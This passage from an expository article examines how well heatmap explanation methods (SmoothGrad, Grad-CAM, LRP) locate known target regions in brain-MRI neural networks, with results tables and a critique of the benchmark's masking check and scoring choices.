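Siegel and colleagues chose *K* by eye. They mapped where voxel brightness correlated with the corrected target and picked the value that best confined the correlations to the target region. *K* ranged from 15 components for the volume of the brain stem to 425 for the surface area of the gyrus rectus, a fold on the underside of the frontal lobe.

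### The masking check

To confirm that the signal was local, they set the target region to zero in every scan and trained new networks on the altered scans. They measured success with *R*², the share of the variation between people that the predictions explain. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average for everyone. The last column of the table shows how much of the correlation map fell inside the target region after the correction.

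| Corrected target | *R*², whole scan | *R*², region masked | Share of correlated voxels inside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.74 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Caudate, volume | 0.88 | 0.03 | 99% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.72 | 0.04 | 90% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.51 | 0.00 | 60% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.27 | 0.00 | 52% |
| Brain stem, volume | 0.77 | 0.31 | 45% |

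The pallidum and caudate lie deep in the brain. The other two regions are gyri, which are folds of the cortex, one at the top of the brain and one buried within the side.

For nearly all targets, prediction failed when the region was masked. Siegel and colleagues call the brain stem a minor exception, but the network kept 40% of its *R*² with that region masked, so the signal was not confined there. Their detailed tables of hits and false positives omit the brain stem and the ventricles.

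The two thickness targets are also less local than their *R*² values of zero suggest, since at least 40% of the correlated voxels lay outside the region. The size of the mask may explain both results. The manuscript on the masking check gives the margin around the region as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another. With a 20 mm margin, the hippocampus mask would also cover the amygdala and much of the temporal lobe, so an *R*² of zero would show only that the signal came from somewhere in that larger area.

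### Four stages and three scores

Siegel and colleagues trained 3D ResNet-50 networks on tasks of increasing realism:

1. **One region.** The network predicts one of ten corrected targets.
2. **Two regions.** The network recognises an "artificial disease", defined by a high value of one corrected target and a low value of another. In one of the two diseases, "patients" have a thick postcentral gyrus for their brain and a small hippocampus.
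3. **Real lesions.** The network predicts the total volume of white matter lesions from FLAIR scans. Software outlines of each person's lesions serve as the reference.
4. **Brain age.** The network predicts age. No ground truth exists, so the researchers compared each person's 17 highest-scoring regions with 17 regions that a review of earlier studies linked to ageing.

The fourth stage tests only plausibility. In the second stage, the networks were 83% and 80% accurate, but about 75% of the people in each dataset were controls, so always answering "control" would have been nearly as accurate as the weaker network.

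They scored the heatmaps in three ways. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all relevance that falls inside the target region:

RMA = Σ |*R*ᵢ| over voxels in the target / Σ |*R*ᵢ| over all voxels

For the true positive rate, or hit rate, they ranked the regions of an atlas by the 99th percentile of the scores within each. A hit means that the target is among the top three:

hit rate = people with the target in the top three / all people

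A random ranking would achieve this about 2–3% of the time. The false positive rate allows a margin of 2 cm around the target. It counts the people for whom any score beyond the margin exceeds *Q*₉₉, the 99th percentile of the scores within it:

false positive rate = people with a score above *Q*₉₉ beyond the margin / all people

By this definition, a single voxel with a strong response in the wrong place is enough to count against a heatmap. A rate of 0.99 means that nearly every heatmap had at least one such voxel, but the wrongly highlighted area could range from a single voxel to half the brain.

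### SmoothGrad succeeds, Grad-CAM and LRP fail

The table gives results for the eight targets that Siegel and colleagues report in detail. They tested four combinations of LRP rules, so the LRP column shows the lowest and highest false positive rates.

| Corrected target | Hit rate, Grad-CAM (last stage) | Hit rate, Grad-CAM (third stage) | Hit rate, SmoothGrad | False positives, LRP | False positives, SmoothGrad |
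|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.11–0.45 | 0.01 |
| Putamen, brightness | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.26–0.48 | 0.01 |
| Caudate, volume | 0.84 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.00 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.41–0.72 | 0.00 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.86–0.99 | 0.04 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.63–0.86 | 0.22 |
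| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.23–0.35 | 0.05 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08–0.22 | 0.02 |

SmoothGrad found the target in at least 99% of people for every measurement, including insular thickness, which the network predicted poorly. A second architecture, a 3D DenseNet-121, gave the same overall pattern. Input × Gradient and DeepLIFT were also reliable. Siegel and colleagues prefer SmoothGrad mainly because it needs no baseline, and they consider even an average brain an arbitrary baseline.

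These results matter because Grad-CAM and LRP are the most common methods in the field. Siegel and colleagues took counts from the brain studies in two reviews of medical imaging. Grad-CAM and its relatives appeared 23 times in one review and 9 times in the other, LRP appeared 5 and 3 times, and SmoothGrad appeared once across both.

Grad-CAM's failures have no single pattern. Using the third stage instead of the last gave smaller cells and raised the hit rate for the hippocampus from 0.06 to 0.65, but lowered it for the caudate from 0.84 to 0.08. Coarse cells make it hard for the target region to rank in the top three, since several structures share one cell and receive similar scores. Dropping negative values may also have contributed, because the target region may lower the output in people whose measurement is below average. This cannot explain a hit rate of zero unless the region also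 failed to stand out in people above the average.

### Why LRP might highlight the ventricles

The false LRP highlights often lay on high-contrast structures such as the ventricles and brain stem. Input × Gradient is the same as LRP-0 throughout a ReLU network and did well, so the fault probably lies in the rules that researchers add to LRP. Siegel and colleagues, who discussed their implementation with two of LRP's developers, suggest three possible causes:

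- The z-plus rule and the α = 2, β = 1 rule may pull relevance towards sharp borders between tissue and fluid.
- Both rules discard or reduce negative contributions. This may help to outline an object in a photograph, but a network that predicts a quantity needs the negative contributions too.
- Extreme brightness values may inflate the relevance of the voxels that have them.

Their own figures give some support to the first and third explanations. Two of the four combinations used the flat rule in the first layer. This rule shares relevance evenly among the voxels under a filter, whatever their brightness. It lowered the average false positive rate from 0.54 to 0.36 when the other convolutional layers used α = 2, β = 1, and from 0.56 to 0.42 when they used z-plus. The rate fell for all eight targets in both cases but stayed far above SmoothGrad's average of 0.04.

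A 2D experiment on photographs also points to contrast. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs. For one group of networks, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. For a second group, half of each had it, and for a third, none did. Only the first group could use the watermark as evidence, and it did, since its area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images in which the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

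The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. Two versions of LRP, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and deconvolution all highlighted the watermark in all three groups. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the heatmaps highlighted that area, while the type of training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector. They also highlighted the watermark much less when Clark and colleagues reversed the scale so that bright areas had low values.

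Some of the highlighting may have been faithful. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on images that had them (0.87 against 0.90), so the watermark affected their output. But this effect could hardly explain why the shortcut made so little difference. The result also casts some doubt on the success of integrated gradients in Guo and colleagues' benchmark, where the reference lay along one of the sharpest borders in the brain. Clark and colleagues did not test SmoothGrad or plain gradients, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether these would resist a watermark.

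### The reversed ranking on photographs

Siegel and colleagues also ran the same methods on 7,769 photographs from the standard ImageNet collection, using a 2D ResNet-50 and object outlines as the reference. The ranking reversed: LRP and Grad-CAM had high relevance mass accuracy, and SmoothGrad did comparatively badly.

They attribute this to differences between photographs and brain images. Grad-CAM suits the large objects in photographs better than small features of the brain. Developers refined LRP's rules on photographs, partly to trace objects with clear outlines. Differences in the brain are often gradual, so the same rules may highlight whatever border is nearby.

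Another explanation is that the two references measure different things. An object's outline shows where the object is, but the network may have used something else. It might recognise a dog by its muzzle alone, or a boat partly by the water. A method that highlighted the whole object would score well on photographs even if its maps did not depend on the network. The constructed target on brain scans prevents most such methods from scoring well. The reversal may therefore show that LRP and Grad-CAM are good at producing plausible maps of photographs, without showing whether those maps are faithful.

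The photograph and brain experiments differed in more than image type. The photograph network chose between classes, whereas most of the brain networks predicted a quantity. The researchers kept only positive relevance for photographs but used absolute values for brains. A closer comparison would train a network to predict a property of one part of a photograph, such as the brightness of an object, after removing from that property whatever the rest of the picture predicts.

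### Can relevance outside the target be faithful?

Siegel and colleagues say in their main text that any relevance outside the target region is a failure of the heatmap method. This is too strong, because the corrected target is defined relative to the rest of the brain. To detect that person B's hippocampus is large for that brain, a network has to use information from both.

A simplified case with one component makes the problem precise. Let *h* be the volume of the hippocampus and *g* the component, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let ρ be their correlation. The corrected target is

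*t* = *h* − ρ · *g*

Linear regression always leaves a remainder that has no correlation with the predictor. So *g* alone cannot predict *t* in a linear model, however much a network with access to both would use it. If *g* explains half of the variation in *h* (ρ² = 0.5), the best linear predictions achieve the following:

| Information available | *R*² | For ρ² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rest of the brain (*g*) | 0 | 0 |
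| Only the hippocampus (*h*) | 1 − ρ² | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The masking check corresponds to the first row. It would give a value near zero whether or not the full network relied on the rest of the brain, so it cannot rule out that relevance there is faithful. It shows that the network needs the target region, but not that it uses nothing else. The researchers could test that by blanking everything except the target region. If *R*² stayed the same, the network would not need the rest of the brain. A drop would suggest that it uses the rest for context, although blanking most of the brain could also remove landmarks that help it measure the region.

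The network may need less context than the example suggests, because linear alignment with scaling already removes much of the difference in head size.

Siegel and colleagues partly concede the point in their supplement, where they write that the correction makes context necessary and that relevance outside the region could reflect suppressor variables. They still argue that heatmaps in medicine should favour regions directly linked to the target. That aim is defensible, but it differs from faithfulness. A method that left out the network's use of context would score higher on this benchmark than one that showed it.

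Context is unlikely to explain all of LRP's false positives. All the methods were applied to the same networks, so if the networks had used the ventricles, SmoothGrad or Input × Gradient should have highlighted them too. The false positives also exceeded almost every score inside the target, whereas relevance from context such as overall brain size should be spread thinly. False positives fell with the flat rule, which suggests that LRP's settings were at least partly responsible. Researchers could test this by replacing the ventricles in one person's scan with someone else's and checking whether the prediction changes.

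### What the 99th percentile removes

Before scoring the brain heatmaps, Siegel and colleagues took absolute values, blurred the maps slightly and set every score below the map's 99th percentile to zero. The cut-off strongly affects relevance mass accuracy. If the percentile is calculated over a whole template of 7.2 million voxels, about 72,000 voxels (72 ml) remain.

For example, suppose the target has 4,000 voxels with a score of 10 and the other 1.5 million brain voxels have scores of about 0.1. The target's scores add up to 40,000 and the rest add up to 150,000, so the accuracy is 21%. After the cut-off, only 68,000 of the weak voxels remain and their scores add up to about 6,800, so the accuracy rises to 85% with the same network and heatmap method.

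The researchers chose this cut-off because it gave the highest scores in nearly all cases. They also scored each method with its own best cut-off, and the ranking hardly changed, so the choice does not explain SmoothGrad's lead. But these scores are for a blurred map with 99% of its voxels removed. The raw SmoothGrad map is likely to be much more speckled and less accurate.

The cut-off also makes it harder to tell whether a network uses context from the rest of the brain. If a network used overall brain size, the relevance might be faint and spread over more than a million voxels, and the cut-off would delete most of it. SmoothGrad's clean maps therefore show that the strongest relevance was in the right place, but the network could still be using the rest of the brain.

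### From one region to a diagnosis

The corrected targets lack the redundancy that can saturate a network trained on Alzheimer's disease, because the correction removes what other regions have in common with the target. The artificial diseases lack it too, because each requires an abnormality in both of its regions. The manuscript on the corrected targets suggests adding a disease that an abnormality in either of two regions could cause. This would be a much harder test for SmoothGrad, since the gradient could be close to zero in people with both abnormalities, and a little noise may not be enough to restore it.

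The lesion task is closer to clinical work. SmoothGrad located the lesions better than the other methods, though less sharply in individuals than it located single regions. But every lesion adds to the total lesion volume, so that measure does not saturate either. SmoothGrad's success is a reason to take its result more seriously in the disagreement over multiple sclerosis and the ventricles. It does not settle the disagreement, because a network that predicts age may respond to very large ventricles in a way that none of these tasks tested.

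Siegel and colleagues trained most networks on about 36,000 people, nearly all scanned on the same type of machine, whereas many Alzheimer's studies have a few hundred patients from dozens of sites. Researchers with such a dataset could run a small version of the benchmark by training their own architecture to predict corrected hippocampal volume from their own scans and checking whether the heatmap highlights the hippocampus. If the network learned the task but the heatmap missed the hippocampus, they would have little reason to trust the same method's heatmaps for a network that predicts a diagnosis.
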